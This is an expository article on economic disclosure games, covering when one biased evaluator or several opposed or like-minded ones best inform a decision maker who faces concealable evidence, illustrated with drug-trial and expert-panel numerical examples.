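# One Biased Evaluator or Several Opposed Ones When Evidence Can Be Hidden

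## How silence is read when evidence can be hidden

Decision makers often get their facts from people who want a particular outcome. Drug companies hire the experts who run the clinical trials on which the US Food and Drug Administration relies, judges hear from plaintiffs and defendants, and legislators take evidence from interest groups. Economists model such cases as persuasion games. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) introduced the name for games in which an interested party tries to influence a decision maker by choosing which data to report. Milgrom hoped these games would show, among other things, how well an adversary system informs decision makers.

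Suppose a regulator must judge whether a new drug works, and the company that makes it has run some trials. The company cannot forge results, because the regulator can check the data, but it can hide an unfavorable trial, and she cannot tell whether it has. In *Investment in Concealable Information*, Xu and Suen (2012) find that one biased evaluator can sometimes serve a decision maker better than two opposed ones when each side has evidence of its own. The usual advice is to hear both sides, for example by also letting a rival manufacturer who wants the drug to fail bring evidence. Each side then has a motive to show what the other would rather hide, so the regulator sees more evidence than either would give her alone. But Xu and Suen point out that many arguments for competition assume the rivals hold the same information. The first question is how much the regulator can learn from a single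 evaluator whose preferences she knows.

### The basic disclosure game

The game has a decision maker and an evaluator, whom many papers call a sender or an expert. The unknown fact, called the state, is 1 if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't. Both players initially give each value a probability of 1/2, called the prior.

The decision maker picks a number between 0 and 1, and her loss is the squared gap between that number and the truth. Her best choice is her belief P, the probability she gives to state 1. Her loss then averages P(1 − P), which is zero when she is certain and 0.25 when P is 1/2. Her expected loss is the average of P(1 − P) over everything the evaluator might report. With no advice, it is 0.25.

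The evaluator has evidence with probability x. The evidence is either favourable or unfavourable, and it is right with probability γ, so a drug that works yields a favourable result with probability γ and a useless drug yields an unfavourable one with the same probability. An evaluator who has evidence can show it or say nothing. An evaluator who has none can only say nothing, and he cannot prove that he has none. Such evidence is concealable, meaning that its holder can withhold it but nobody can fake it. One reason to rule out forgery is that an evaluator would face a large penalty if anyone found his report untrue.

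The evaluator wants the decision maker to put a high probability on the drug working, whether or not it does. The decision maker knows about this bias.

The game differs from cheap talk, in which people make claims that nobody can check. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) note in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that adding such claims to the game would change nothing, because an evaluator who always wants a higher belief would make whatever claim raised it.

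### Unraveling

If everybody knows the evaluator has evidence, he cannot profit from hiding it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with boxes of apples. A box holds anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but he may not lie. If he writes "at least six" on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven could have charged more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Because buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller can do no better than to state the true number.

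Economists call this unraveling. Sellers with the best goods disclose their quality first, which lowers the average quality among those who stay silent. The next best then have a reason to disclose, and this continues until staying silent is no better than admitting to having the worst goods. The drug example has only two kinds of evidence, so unraveling takes one step. Suppose the evidence is right 90% of the time. A company with a favourable trial shows it, and the regulator's belief goes to 0.9. If the company stays silent, she infers that the trial went badly and her belief goes to 0.1, the same as if the company had published the bad result.

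This argument involves no rival. Grossman proved the result for a monopolist who will never deal with the same customers again, the seller with the strongest motive to mislead. If unraveling always worked, a decision maker would not need an opponent to get evidence disclosed.

It depends, however, on Milgrom's explicit assumption that the buyer can check both the seller's data and the statement that there are no more data. Milgrom suggested dropping the second part by making the number of data points random and impossible to verify, but he did not pursue the idea.

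### Possible ignorance and the silence belief

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. If unraveling worked, they would publish it. Later models have taken from Dye the explanation that a manager may not have the information at all. Investors then can't tell a silent manager with bad news from one with no news. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, for instance, the seller's test of his product is sometimes inconclusive. He announces high quality when he finds it and stays silent when he finds low quality, so buyers can't tell whether his silence means low quality or an inconclusive test.

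The decision maker can still infer from silence how likely a drug is to work. Suppose the company has evidence with probability 0.8, the evidence is right 90% of the time, and the company hides every unfavourable result. Suppose also that 500 of 1,000 drugs work. Among those 500, the company gets a favourable result for 360, an unfavourable one for 40 and nothing for 100. Among the 500 useless drugs, it gets a favourable result for 40, an unfavourable one for 360 and nothing for 100. The company therefore stays silent about 140 drugs that work and 460 that don't. After silence, the regulator should give the drug a 140/600 probability of working, or about 0.233, which is the silence belief.

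Xu and Suen give the general formula. If the evaluator hides bad evidence with probability t, then

$$\text{silence belief} = \frac{1 - x + x(1-\gamma)t}{2(1-x) + xt}$$

With x = 0.8, γ = 0.9 and t = 1, this is 0.28/1.2, the same 0.233. The company does want to hide its bad results, because publishing one would lower the regulator's belief to 0.1, while silence lowers it only to 0.233. The two are in equilibrium when the regulator reads silence correctly and the company can do no better given that reading.

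Hiding bad results raises the regulator's average loss to about 0.143, from the 0.122 she would face if the company published everything. The company shows a favourable result 40% of the time, leaving a loss of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and stays silent 60% of the time, leaving a loss of 0.233 × 0.767, or about 0.179. Her loss therefore falls by 0.107 from 0.25, compared with 0.128 under an open evaluator, so she keeps five sixths of the benefit even though the company suppresses every bad result it finds.

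She keeps it only because she reads silence sceptically. If she took silence at face value and stayed at 1/2, her expected loss would be 0.186. One third of her extra loss compared with full publication would come from the hiding and two thirds from her credulity.

How she should read silence also depends on the evaluator's bias. If he wanted the drug to fail and hid every favourable result, the silence belief would be 0.767. If he showed whatever he had, it would stay at 0.5. Knowing his bias is therefore useful in practice, because otherwise she would have to average over the possibilities.

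The problem shrinks as the evaluator becomes more likely to have evidence:

| Chance that the evaluator has evidence | Silence belief | Expected loss when he hides bad results | Expected loss if he showed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.456 | 0.232 | 0.218 |
| 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.197 | 0.170 |
| 0.8 | 0.233 | 0.143 | 0.122 |
| 0.95 | 0.138 | 0.105 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Hiding evidence does the most damage in the middle rows. An evaluator who rarely has evidence has little to hide, and one who nearly always has it can't easily pass off silence as ignorance. Unraveling is complete in the last row.

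Kartik, Lee and Suen let the evidence leave an informed evaluator with any of a range of beliefs, since real evidence comes in more than two strengths. He shows evidence that puts his belief above a threshold and hides evidence that puts it below. The silence belief is a weighted average of the prior and the average belief that the hidden evidence would produce, and the weights are the chances that silence comes from ignorance and from concealment. (In the two-result example the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.1 is again 0.233.) If showing and hiding are both free, the threshold equals the silence belief, because an evaluator at the threshold must be indifferent between showing and hiding.

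When more than two results are possible, a company may publish evidence that is worse than the prior. Suppose an informed company's evidence is equally likely to leave it with any belief between 0 and 1, and the company is again informed with probability 0.8. It then hides only evidence that puts the drug's chances below a threshold of about 0.31. A company whose trials put the chances at 0.4 will publish them, although the prior is 0.5, because silence would lower the decision maker's belief further. Kartik and colleagues also show that no other threshold would produce a lower silence belief, so in equilibrium the decision maker is as sceptical as any threshold could justify. An evaluator who is more likely to have evidence also shows more of it, a result that goes back to Jung and Kwon (1988), *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

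*Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) studies a game in which the state can change over time and the evaluator cares about the decision maker's belief at every moment. Old bad evidence proves that the state was bad when the evidence arrived, but the state may have improved since, so revealing the evidence does less damage as it ages. For each piece of bad evidence, there comes a date when disclosing it would leave the decision maker with a more favorable belief than continued silence would. The evaluator gains nothing by delaying good evidence that carries a date. If the evidence is undated and the decision maker expects him to disclose at once, he can hold it back briefly and present it as new.

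### Two facts about Bayesian beliefs

A Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, cannot expect her belief to move in a particular direction. If she expected it to rise, she should have raised it already. In the running example, the regulator's belief goes to 0.9 with probability 0.4 and to 0.233 with probability 0.6, which averages to the prior of 0.5. So the company's hiding does not raise her belief on average. The company gains 0.133 in the 40% of cases where it hides a bad result and loses 0.267 in the 20% of cases where it has nothing to show and she suspects it anyway, and these cancel out. Hiding does raise the credulous regulator's average belief, to 0.66.

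Milgrom's proof of unraveling uses the same fact. His seller can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would. Both estimates must also average to the prior. Since the buyer's estimate is never below the full-data estimate and their averages are equal, the two are always equal, and the seller has hidden nothing that would change the buyer's estimate. The first step fails if an evaluator may have no evidence, because he cannot prove that he has none. His own estimate is then 0.5, but he has to accept 0.233.

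This average uses the decision maker's own probabilities, so an evaluator who knows more than she does will have a different forecast. For example, a company that has just hidden a failed trial expects further independent evidence to lower her belief.

The second fact is a test for whether one source is more informative than another. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defined source A as more informative than source B if, in every decision problem, any level of risk attainable with B is also attainable with A. For cases with two states, he proved that this holds exactly when one can reproduce B by randomly scrambling A's reports, which is much easier to check. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* compares a signal that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. Reversing one in three of the first signal's reports at random reproduces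 the second, but no scrambling of the second can reproduce the first.

Starting from a prior of 1/2, the better signal moves the decision maker's belief to 0.8 or 0.2, and the worse one moves it to 0.6 or 0.4. Both pairs average 0.5, but the first is further apart. More generally, a more informative source spreads beliefs more widely around the same average. With this prior and squared-error loss, the expected loss is exactly 0.25 minus the variance of the decision maker's belief.

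By this standard, an evaluator who publishes everything is more informative than one who hides bad results, because hiding them scrambles the evidence by making a bad result look the same as no result. Whatever losses they face, all decision makers would prefer the open evaluator.

Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked, though. The company and an equally well-informed evaluator with the opposite bias both give an expected loss of 0.143. But suppose a regulator approves a drug only when its probability of working is at least 0.8. The company's evidence can raise her estimate to 0.9, while the opposed evaluator's can never raise it above 0.767, so his reports are useless to her. For a regulator who keeps a drug on the market unless its probability of working falls below 0.2, the company is useless instead. Which single biased evaluator to consult therefore depends on the mistake the decision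 maker most wants to avoid.

Blackwell also considered combinations of conditionally independent sources, meaning sources whose errors are unrelated once the true state is fixed. Replacing one source in such a combination with a more informative one always improves the combination. A decision maker can also ignore any report, so adding a second evaluator can hurt her only if it changes what the first one finds or shows.

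## Models in which the evaluators already hold the evidence

Whether a second evaluator changes what the first one shows depends on who holds the evidence. In the classic argument for hearing both sides, both evaluators hold all the evidence. In later models, each evaluator has its own evidence, or both see the same evidence only some of the time. In several of these later models, two evaluators with the same bias do better than two with opposite biases.

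### Rivals who both know everything

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. According to Vaccari (2023), the idea that a decision maker can rely on such parties assumes that they are well informed and that they would lose more by misreporting than they could gain.

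A sophisticated decision maker who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition between them, because unraveling reveals all the relevant facts to her. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can make up for her shortcomings when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This is because any mistaken belief then leaves one of them worse off than the truth would, and that party holds the proof that would correct it.

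Suppose the drug company and a rival manufacturer are both certain to have the results of the same trial, and the regulator naively infers nothing from silence. If only the company reports, it publishes good results and hides bad ones, so her belief stays at 1/2 after a bad result and her expected loss is 0.17. If the rival also reports, he publishes every bad result and her loss falls to 0.09. A sceptical regulator would have a loss of 0.09 with the company alone, so in this example adding the rival helps only the naive regulator.

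Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study senders who start with no private information and choose what to communicate. They find that competition has an ambiguous effect in general, but does no harm if each sender can bring about any more informative outcome by himself, whatever the others do. Milgrom and Roberts's rivals are in a similar position, since each holds whatever the other might hide, but a rival who has only his own trials is not, because he cannot publish the company's.

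### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an adversarial procedure, in which an arbitrator hears two opposed parties, with an inquisitorial one, in which she investigates for herself. Shin assumes the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties, and still finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior.

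A small example shows how this can happen. Let the evidence be perfect and the prior 1/2. The company has the evidence with probability *a* and shows it only if the drug works. The rival has it with probability *b* and shows it only if the drug doesn't. A neutral investigator has it with the average probability, (*a* + *b*)/2, and always shows it. The expected losses are

$$\text{two advocates: } \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{2\,[(1-a)+(1-b)]} \qquad \text{investigator: } \frac{(1-a)+(1-b)}{8}$$

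The two losses are equal when *a* and *b* are equal, and otherwise the advocates do better. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, the loss is 0.08 with the advocates and 0.125 with the investigator. If both advocates are silent, the regulator suspects the company of hiding evidence, because it usually has some, and lowers her belief to 0.2. In effect, she puts the burden of proof on the better-informed side. When a neutral investigator finds nothing, the regulator has no reason to change her belief.

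In the 1997 version of the paper, Shin describes increasing marginal returns to an interested party's information but not to the arbitrator's own. The example shows the same pattern. With *b* fixed at 0.5, raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.029, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers it by 0.054. The investigator's loss, by contrast, falls at a constant rate as her information improves.

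Shin compares two advocates with one neutral source, which doesn't show how much the second advocate adds. In the example, consulting only the company, with *a* = 0.8, gives a loss of 0.083, compared with 0.125 for the neutral investigator. Adding the poorly informed rival lowers the loss only to 0.080. Most of the advantage over the neutral investigator therefore comes from consulting a well-informed party whose bias the regulator knows.

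### When each side has its own evidence

In this case, the company and its rival have separate, conditionally independent trials, each available with probability 0.8 and right 90% of the time, as before. Kartik and colleagues prove that if showing and hiding evidence are both free, each evaluator discloses the same evidence he would if he were the only evaluator, a result they call strategic irrelevance.

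A Bayesian regulator starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the drug works and multiplies them by a factor for each independent report. A favourable result from the company multiplies the odds by 9, an unfavourable one by 1/9, and silence by 0.28/0.92, or about 0.30. Whatever factor the rival's report contributes, a company with a bad result keeps the odds higher by hiding it. If the rival shows a bad result, hiding leaves the regulator's belief that the drug works at 0.033 instead of 0.012. If the rival is silent, hiding leaves it at 0.5 instead of 0.27. The company therefore hides its bad results whether or not it has a rival, and the rival hides his good ones.

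The result also holds when evidence varies in strength. At the disclosure threshold, the evaluator's own belief equals the silence belief. He therefore has no reason to expect the other evaluator's report to move her toward or away from his view, and he stays indifferent between showing and hiding his evidence. Kartik and colleagues extend the result to any number of evaluators, and to any evaluator who always prefers a higher belief or always a lower one. If the evaluators report in turn, the first still behaves as if he were alone, and the second adjusts his threshold to what the first has shown.

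Since the first evaluator shows just as much as before, a second one always helps. In the running example, the regulator's loss falls from 0.143 with the company alone to about 0.100 with both:

| Company | Rival | Probability | Belief that the drug works | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a good result | Silent | 0.342 | 0.967 | 0.011 |
| Silent | Shows a bad result | 0.342 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
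| Shows a good result | Shows a bad result | 0.058 | 0.5 | 0.014 |
| Silent | Silent | 0.258 | 0.5 | 0.064 |

Almost two thirds of the remaining loss comes from the last row, where the company and the rival are both silent. The company's silence counts against the drug as much as the rival's counts in its favour, so the regulator's belief returns to 1/2.

This cancellation protects a naive regulator, who ignores silence. Adding the rival lowers her loss from 0.186 to 0.104, just above the sceptical regulator's 0.100. She is right to ignore silence when both sides are silent, and when only one side speaks, her only error is to underestimate what the other side's silence adds. Opposition can therefore make up for a regulator's lack of sophistication, as Milgrom and Roberts argued, even when neither side knows everything.

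Cancellation wastes information for a regulator who reads silence correctly. If the rival is replaced by a second evaluator who also wants the drug approved and has his own trial, both evaluators hide bad results, and the regulator's belief drops to 0.085 when both are silent. Her expected loss is 0.093, lower than with the opposed pair. The irrelevance result shows that adding an evaluator helps, but it gives no reason to prefer an opponent to an ally.

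### When both sides may have the same evidence

Suppose instead that there is only one trial, and the company and the rival each independently obtain it with some probability. The irrelevance result no longer applies. In an appendix, Kartik and colleagues show that opposed evaluators in this position each disclose strictly less than they would alone, even when disclosing is free.

When the company has a rival, silence may mean that the rival is hiding a good result, not only that the company is hiding a bad one. This raises the decision-maker's belief after silence, so the company can hide more evidence without being worse off than if it had shown it. The rival gains in the same way from the company's presence.

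In the previous section's example of graded evidence, a company that had the trial with probability 0.8 hid evidence below about 0.31. If a rival also has the trial with probability 0.8, the silence belief becomes 0.5 by symmetry, so the company hides everything below 0.5 and the rival hides everything above it. The regulator is still better off, because the rival shows whatever the company has stopped showing just as often as the company did, and the regulator now sees any given piece of evidence with probability 0.8.

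A rival who is rarely informed replaces less of the evidence that the company stops disclosing. If he has the trial with probability only 0.2, the company's threshold rises from 0.309 to 0.333, and evidence between those values comes out 20% of the time instead of 80%. Kartik and colleagues conclude that some decision makers would strictly prefer a single evaluator. This is true of someone who needs to know the evidence itself, for example whether it fell inside that narrow band, but not of a regulator who cares only whether the drug works. Her beliefs above 1/3 arise as often as before. Her other beliefs keep the same average but spread further apart, because the rival sometimes shows very bad evidence that the company would have hidden. She is therefore better off, by the comparison of information sources in the previous section, though her squared loss falls only from 0.198 to 0.196. So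 in this setting, with no costs, less disclosure by each evaluator doesn't leave such a regulator with less information overall.

By contrast, like-minded evaluators who may see the same trial each disclose more than they would alone. Each knows that the other may also be withholding the bad result, which makes their joint silence more suspicious. Kartik and colleagues show that the pair is equivalent to one evaluator who has the trial whenever either of them does. Two companies that each have the trial with a probability of 0.8 act like one that has it with a probability of 0.96.

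With the two-result evidence of the running example, the regulator's expected losses are:

| Evidence | Company alone | Company and opposed rival | Company and like-minded ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trials | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| One trial, which each has or lacks independently | 0.143 | 0.122 | 0.102 |
| One trial, which both have or both lack | 0.143 | 0.122 | 0.143 |

The ally is better than the rival in the first two rows and useless in the last, where he never has anything the company lacks.

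### Opposed and like-minded panels

*Strategic Information Revelation when Experts Compete to Influence* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2011) presents an early model in which a judge hears experts who can hide their evidence. Each expert either knows the true state exactly or knows nothing. The judge may do best with experts who share the same extreme aim, rather than with opposed experts. The judge can also be worse off when an expert becomes more likely to be informed.

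Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2017), in *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*, study when each kind of panel is better. In one example, a government must decide how strict an environmental regulation should be, from 0 (none) to 1 (the strictest possible). The right level is also between 0 and 1, and the government's loss grows with the distance between that level and the one it chooses. A pro-industry expert always wants 0 and a pro-environment expert always wants 1. Each knows the right level with probability α, which the paper calls the expert's quality.

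If either expert reveals the right level, the government chooses it. If neither does, the government chooses a default action, *y*. A pro-industry expert reveals any level below *y*, since that lowers the regulation, and hides any level above *y*. A pro-environment expert does the reverse. The government expects this and sets *y* to minimise its loss over the levels that could have gone unreported.

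Write L(*y*) for the expected loss from levels below the default if nobody ever reported them, and R(*y*) for the loss from levels above it. Let *k* be the probability that both experts are uninformed. Then the government's loss is the smallest value, over all *y*, of

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{one pro-industry expert:}\quad & (1-\alpha)L(y)+R(y)\\
\text{two opposed experts:}\quad & (1-\alpha)L(y)+(1-\alpha)R(y)\\
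\text{two pro-industry experts:}\quad & k\,L(y)+R(y)
\end{aligned}$$

With two opposed experts, every level would be reported by one expert or the other, but never by both. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that the pair works like a single unbiased expert of quality α. Two pro-industry experts would report only the levels below the default, but because either of them can report those, they work like one biased expert of higher quality.

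The simplest case has every level equally likely to be right, a squared-error loss and a quality of 1/2. L(*y*) is then *y*³/3 and R(*y*) is (1 − *y*)³/3, which gives these results:

| Panel | Default action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 0.5 | 0.0833 |
| One pro-industry expert | 0.586 | 0.0572 |
| Two opposed experts | 0.5 | 0.0417 |
| Two pro-industry experts, informed independently | 0.667 | 0.0370 |
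| Two pro-industry experts, both informed or both not | 0.586 | 0.0572 |

The opposed pair and the independent pro-industry pair each reveal the right level half of the time, but the government can infer more from the pro-industry pair's silence. Two pro-industry experts would never report a level above 0.667, so when they are silent, there is a two-thirds chance that the right level is above 0.667. When the opposed pair is silent, the government learns nothing about the right level, which could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. The government acts on what it infers, and its average loss after silence is 0.074 with the pro-industry pair, compared with 0.083 with the opposed pair.

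In the last row of the table, either both experts are informed or neither is, so the second pro-industry expert never knows anything that the first doesn't, and the loss returns to that of a single expert. The opposed pair's loss stays at 0.0417 however their access is related, because no level's disclosure depends on both experts. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that there is always a cutoff correlation below which a like-minded panel is better and above which an opposed panel is better. In this example the cutoff is about 0.20. At that correlation, learning that one expert is informed raises the chance that the other is from 50% to about 60%, so a small overlap in access is enough to favour the opposed panel.

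Negative correlation favors a pair of experts with the same bias even more. Suppose there are two places to look, one expert searches each, and exactly one expert is sure to find the answer. The government then knows that one of them is informed, so if both stay silent, it can infer that one is hiding evidence. The evidence therefore unravels, and the loss with two experts who share a bias falls to zero.

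#### When independent experts should share a bias

If the experts' chances of being informed are independent, two conditions together guarantee that a like-minded panel is better at every quality. The first is that the distribution of the right level is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. This rules out distributions that cluster too tightly around one value or put too much weight on the extremes, but uniform and normal distributions qualify. The second limits how sharply the loss rises for large errors. For a loss function *v*, the ratio *v″*/*v′* must never increase with the size of the error, as is true of squared error.

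Both conditions limit a weakness of the like-minded panel. The government's default after silence is far from the middle, so it makes a large error if the right level is near 0 and both pro-industry experts are uninformed. Bhattacharya and colleagues show by example that dropping either condition can make the opposed panel better. In one example, the loss from an error of size *d* is exp(10*d*²) − 1, which punishes large errors severely, and the opposed panel is slightly better, with a loss of 1.06 against 1.07. In the other, the loss is squared error, but three quarters of the probability lies within a distance δ of 1/2. The opposed panel is better when δ is below 0.135. The government then already has a good idea of the right level, and its default hardly moves after silence, so like-minded experts hide nearly half of the range and the government gets little in return.

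The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and many standard models satisfy them. They also extend to larger panels, where it is best to give every independent expert the same bias. In the uniform example, four pro-industry experts of quality 1/2 leave a loss of 0.013, while two on each side leave 0.021. With two experts, a like-minded panel is also better when their qualities differ enough, for any continuous distribution that gives every level some weight.

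In the paper, a like-minded panel of positively correlated experts can be best only at intermediate quality, given squared error and a symmetric, log-concave distribution. A second expert adds little when experts rarely know anything or when the first nearly always knows the answer. Part of this result depends on how correlation is measured. The paper holds the covariance fixed, and as quality approaches 0 or 1, a fixed covariance implies that the two experts are almost always informed together. With the ordinary correlation coefficient, the cutoff in the uniform example rises from about 0.05 at a quality of 0.1 to 0.20 at 0.5 and 0.28 at 0.9, so high quality does not hurt the like-minded panel by this measure.

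Unlike the drug trials, these experts are never wrong. Bhattacharya and colleagues also examined a version with two possible states and experts who are sometimes wrong, and proved that a small enough amount of noise does not change the ranking of the panels. The drug example, with its 10% error rate, is consistent with this, as the like-minded pair leaves 0.093 and the opposed pair 0.100.

In practice, bias and access to information tend to go together. Two industry lobbyists may draw on the same contacts, and two environmental scientists may read the same journals. A government that replaces one of the lobbyists with a scientist then gets both an opposed bias and a separate source, whereas in the model it can change one without the other. Bhattacharya and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of transparency rules that make panel members share their documents whoever they are.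 Such rules raise the correlation and so favour an opposed panel. The case for like-minded experts fails if they would all use the same sources, as in the last row of the table. It also weakens if experts must work to become informed, since like-minded experts can leave the work to each other.

### Cross-examination

In all these models, an opponent can answer only with his own evidence, but in a courtroom he can also cross-examine the other side's witnesses about what they left out. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore thought no legal device was better than cross-examination for discovering the truth, while critics have long complained that a skilled lawyer can use it to make an honest witness look like a liar. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) ask whether cross-examination improves verdicts in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*.

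The arbitrator must rule for a plaintiff or a defendant. In the numerical example, each side is equally likely to be right. There is always one piece of evidence, which points to the correct side 70% of the time, and half of the time there is also a second piece that shows for certain which side is right. Each party pays to search, and a party whose search succeeds finds all the evidence that exists. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so he loses if neither party shows any evidence. If the first piece favours him and the second proves him wrong, he shows only the first. If the defendant has found the second piece, he produces it and wins; otherwise he can cross-examine.

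Fluet and Lanzi treat cross-examination as an imperfect test of whether the plaintiff withheld evidence. Some plaintiffs who hid evidence pass it, and some honest ones fail. The defendant's lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail whether or not evidence was hidden, so he makes the test as harsh as he can while a failure still just persuades the arbitrator to rule against the plaintiff. After a failure, she therefore thinks either verdict is equally likely to be right, and she gains nothing by acting on it. For any given evidence and search effort, she makes as many mistakes as she would without cross-examination, but some of them now favour the defendant instead of the plaintiff.

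The verdicts then get worse because both parties search less. The plaintiff has less to gain from evidence that cross-examination may discredit, and the defendant can rely on questioning instead of proof. In the example, the plaintiff's chance of finding the evidence falls from 0.856 to 0.794 and the defendant's from 0.503 to 0.308. The share of correct verdicts drops from 76.8% to 73.7%, compared with 85% for an arbitrator who could see all the evidence herself.

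Redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer questions the plaintiff again, repairs much of the damage done by cross-examination. The defendant's lawyer can no longer gain by mixing weak grounds for suspicion with strong ones, because the plaintiff's lawyer would separate them, so he chooses a narrower test. Honest plaintiffs now fail it about 5% of the time instead of 44%, and those who hid evidence fail about 55% of the time instead of 85%. The arbitrator learns as much as she would by asking the questions herself under the same limits, and 77.4% of verdicts are correct, slightly more than with no questioning.

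Even this small gain depends on the test. Fluet and Lanzi repeat the calculation with a test whose answers more often suggest concealment, for both honest and dishonest plaintiffs. Correct verdicts fall to 71.7% with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with redirect, so the arbitrator would do better to allow no questioning.

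## Models in which showing or hiding evidence is costly

In most of the models so far, an evaluator can show or hide evidence for free. If the evaluators' evidence is also separate, each shows what he would have shown alone, and a second evaluator can only help. In practice, showing evidence often costs something. A firm in litigation pays lawyers to sort and redact its documents, and a drinks company that lists its ingredients may give away a recipe. Hiding evidence can be expensive too. In January 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

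Kartik and colleagues call the cost of showing evidence a disclosure cost and the cost of hiding it a concealment cost. An evaluator may face both, so they use the difference between the two. If disclosure costs more, adding a second evaluator makes the first one hide more, and the decision maker can end up less informed. If concealment costs more, the second evaluator makes the first one show more. Both results hold whether the two evaluators want the same verdict or opposite ones.

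### Information validates the prior

The explanation starts from the fact that a Bayesian cannot expect new evidence to move her own belief in a particular direction, but can expect it to move someone else's. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that if two people start from different beliefs but agree on how reliable the evidence is, each expects it to move the other's belief, on average, towards his or her own, and expects more informative evidence to move it further.

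Suppose Anne thinks a drug has a 0.5 probability of working and Bob thinks the probability is 0.2. They are about to see the result of a test that is right 90% of the time. A favourable result would raise Bob's probability to 0.692 and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.027. Anne thinks the two results are equally likely, so she expects Bob's probability to average 0.360. A favourable result would raise Anne's probability to 0.9 and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.1. Bob thinks a favourable result has only a 26% chance, so he expects Anne's probability to average 0.308.

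| Accuracy of the test | Where Anne expects Bob to end up | Where Bob expects Anne to end up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.233 | 0.452 |
| 90% | 0.360 | 0.308 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.200 |

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) give a short proof for the case of two states in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Any test result multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, so Bob's odds stay at a quarter of Anne's. If her belief is *a*, his is *a*/(4 − 3*a*), a curve that bends upward. Anne expects her own belief to average 0.5 whatever the test, but a better test spreads it more widely around 0.5. Spreading a quantity out around the same average raises the average of any upward-bending function of it, so Anne expects Bob's belief to be higher on average under a better test.

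The theorem is about the average over possible results, so a single result can widen the gap between Anne's and Bob's beliefs. If the 70% test comes out favourable, Anne moves to 0.7 and Bob to 0.368, so the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.332. Before the test, though, both expect the gap to shrink. Anne expects it to average 0.267, and Bob expects 0.252.

With more than two states, the theorem needs extra conditions. The two people's beliefs must differ in a consistent direction, and higher results must always point towards higher states. *Online Appendix to Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) gives an example in which one person expects evidence to move the other's estimate away from her own, because the evidence breaks the second condition. The same can happen with a drug whose effect is 0, 1/2 or 1 and a test that reveals only whether the effect is middling (1/2) or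 extreme (0 or 1). Anne gives the three values probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Bob gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Anne expects the test to show an extreme effect, which Bob would take as a sign that the drug works very well. She therefore expects his estimate of the effect to rise from 0.7 to 0.767, further from her own estimate of 0.2. The disclosure models below that rely on the theorem have two states, so the conditions always hold. *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025) reports a laboratory test of the theorem on people.

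### The marginal evaluator

All players in a disclosure game start from the same prior, but when an evaluator hides evidence, his belief differs from the decision maker's because he knows something the decision maker doesn't. A second evaluator's effect on him depends on whether his belief is higher or lower than the decision maker's.

In the graded-evidence example from the earlier sections, a company is informed with probability 0.8, and an informed company is equally likely to hold any belief between 0 and 1. Costs are in the same units as the regulator's belief, so a disclosure cost of 0.1 hurts the company as much as a fall of 0.1 in her belief. With no costs, the company's threshold and the silence belief are both 0.309. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the company shows evidence only above 0.418, and the silence belief is 0.318. A company exactly at the threshold is now more confident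 in the drug than the regulator would be after silence, by exactly the disclosure cost.

Now suppose the regulator will also see an independent test that is right 90% of the time. If the marginal company shows its evidence, her belief matches the company's at 0.418, and the company expects the test to leave it there on average. Showing is still worth 0.318 after the cost. If the company hides its evidence, her belief starts at 0.318, but the company expects the test to raise it to 0.379 on average. Hiding is now better, so companies with somewhat stronger evidence start to hide it too. Silence then looks less bad, which encourages more hiding, until the threshold settles at about 0.63.

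With a concealment cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.218 and the silence belief is again 0.318, so the marginal company now thinks less of the drug than the regulator does. It accepts the penalty for hiding in exchange for her higher belief. But it expects the test to lower that belief to 0.257. Hiding then yields 0.157 after the penalty and showing yields 0.218, so the company shows its evidence.

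| Cost to the company | Threshold with no other source | Threshold when the regulator also has a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for hiding | 0.218 | 0.103 |
| None | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 0.1 for showing | 0.418 | 0.634 |

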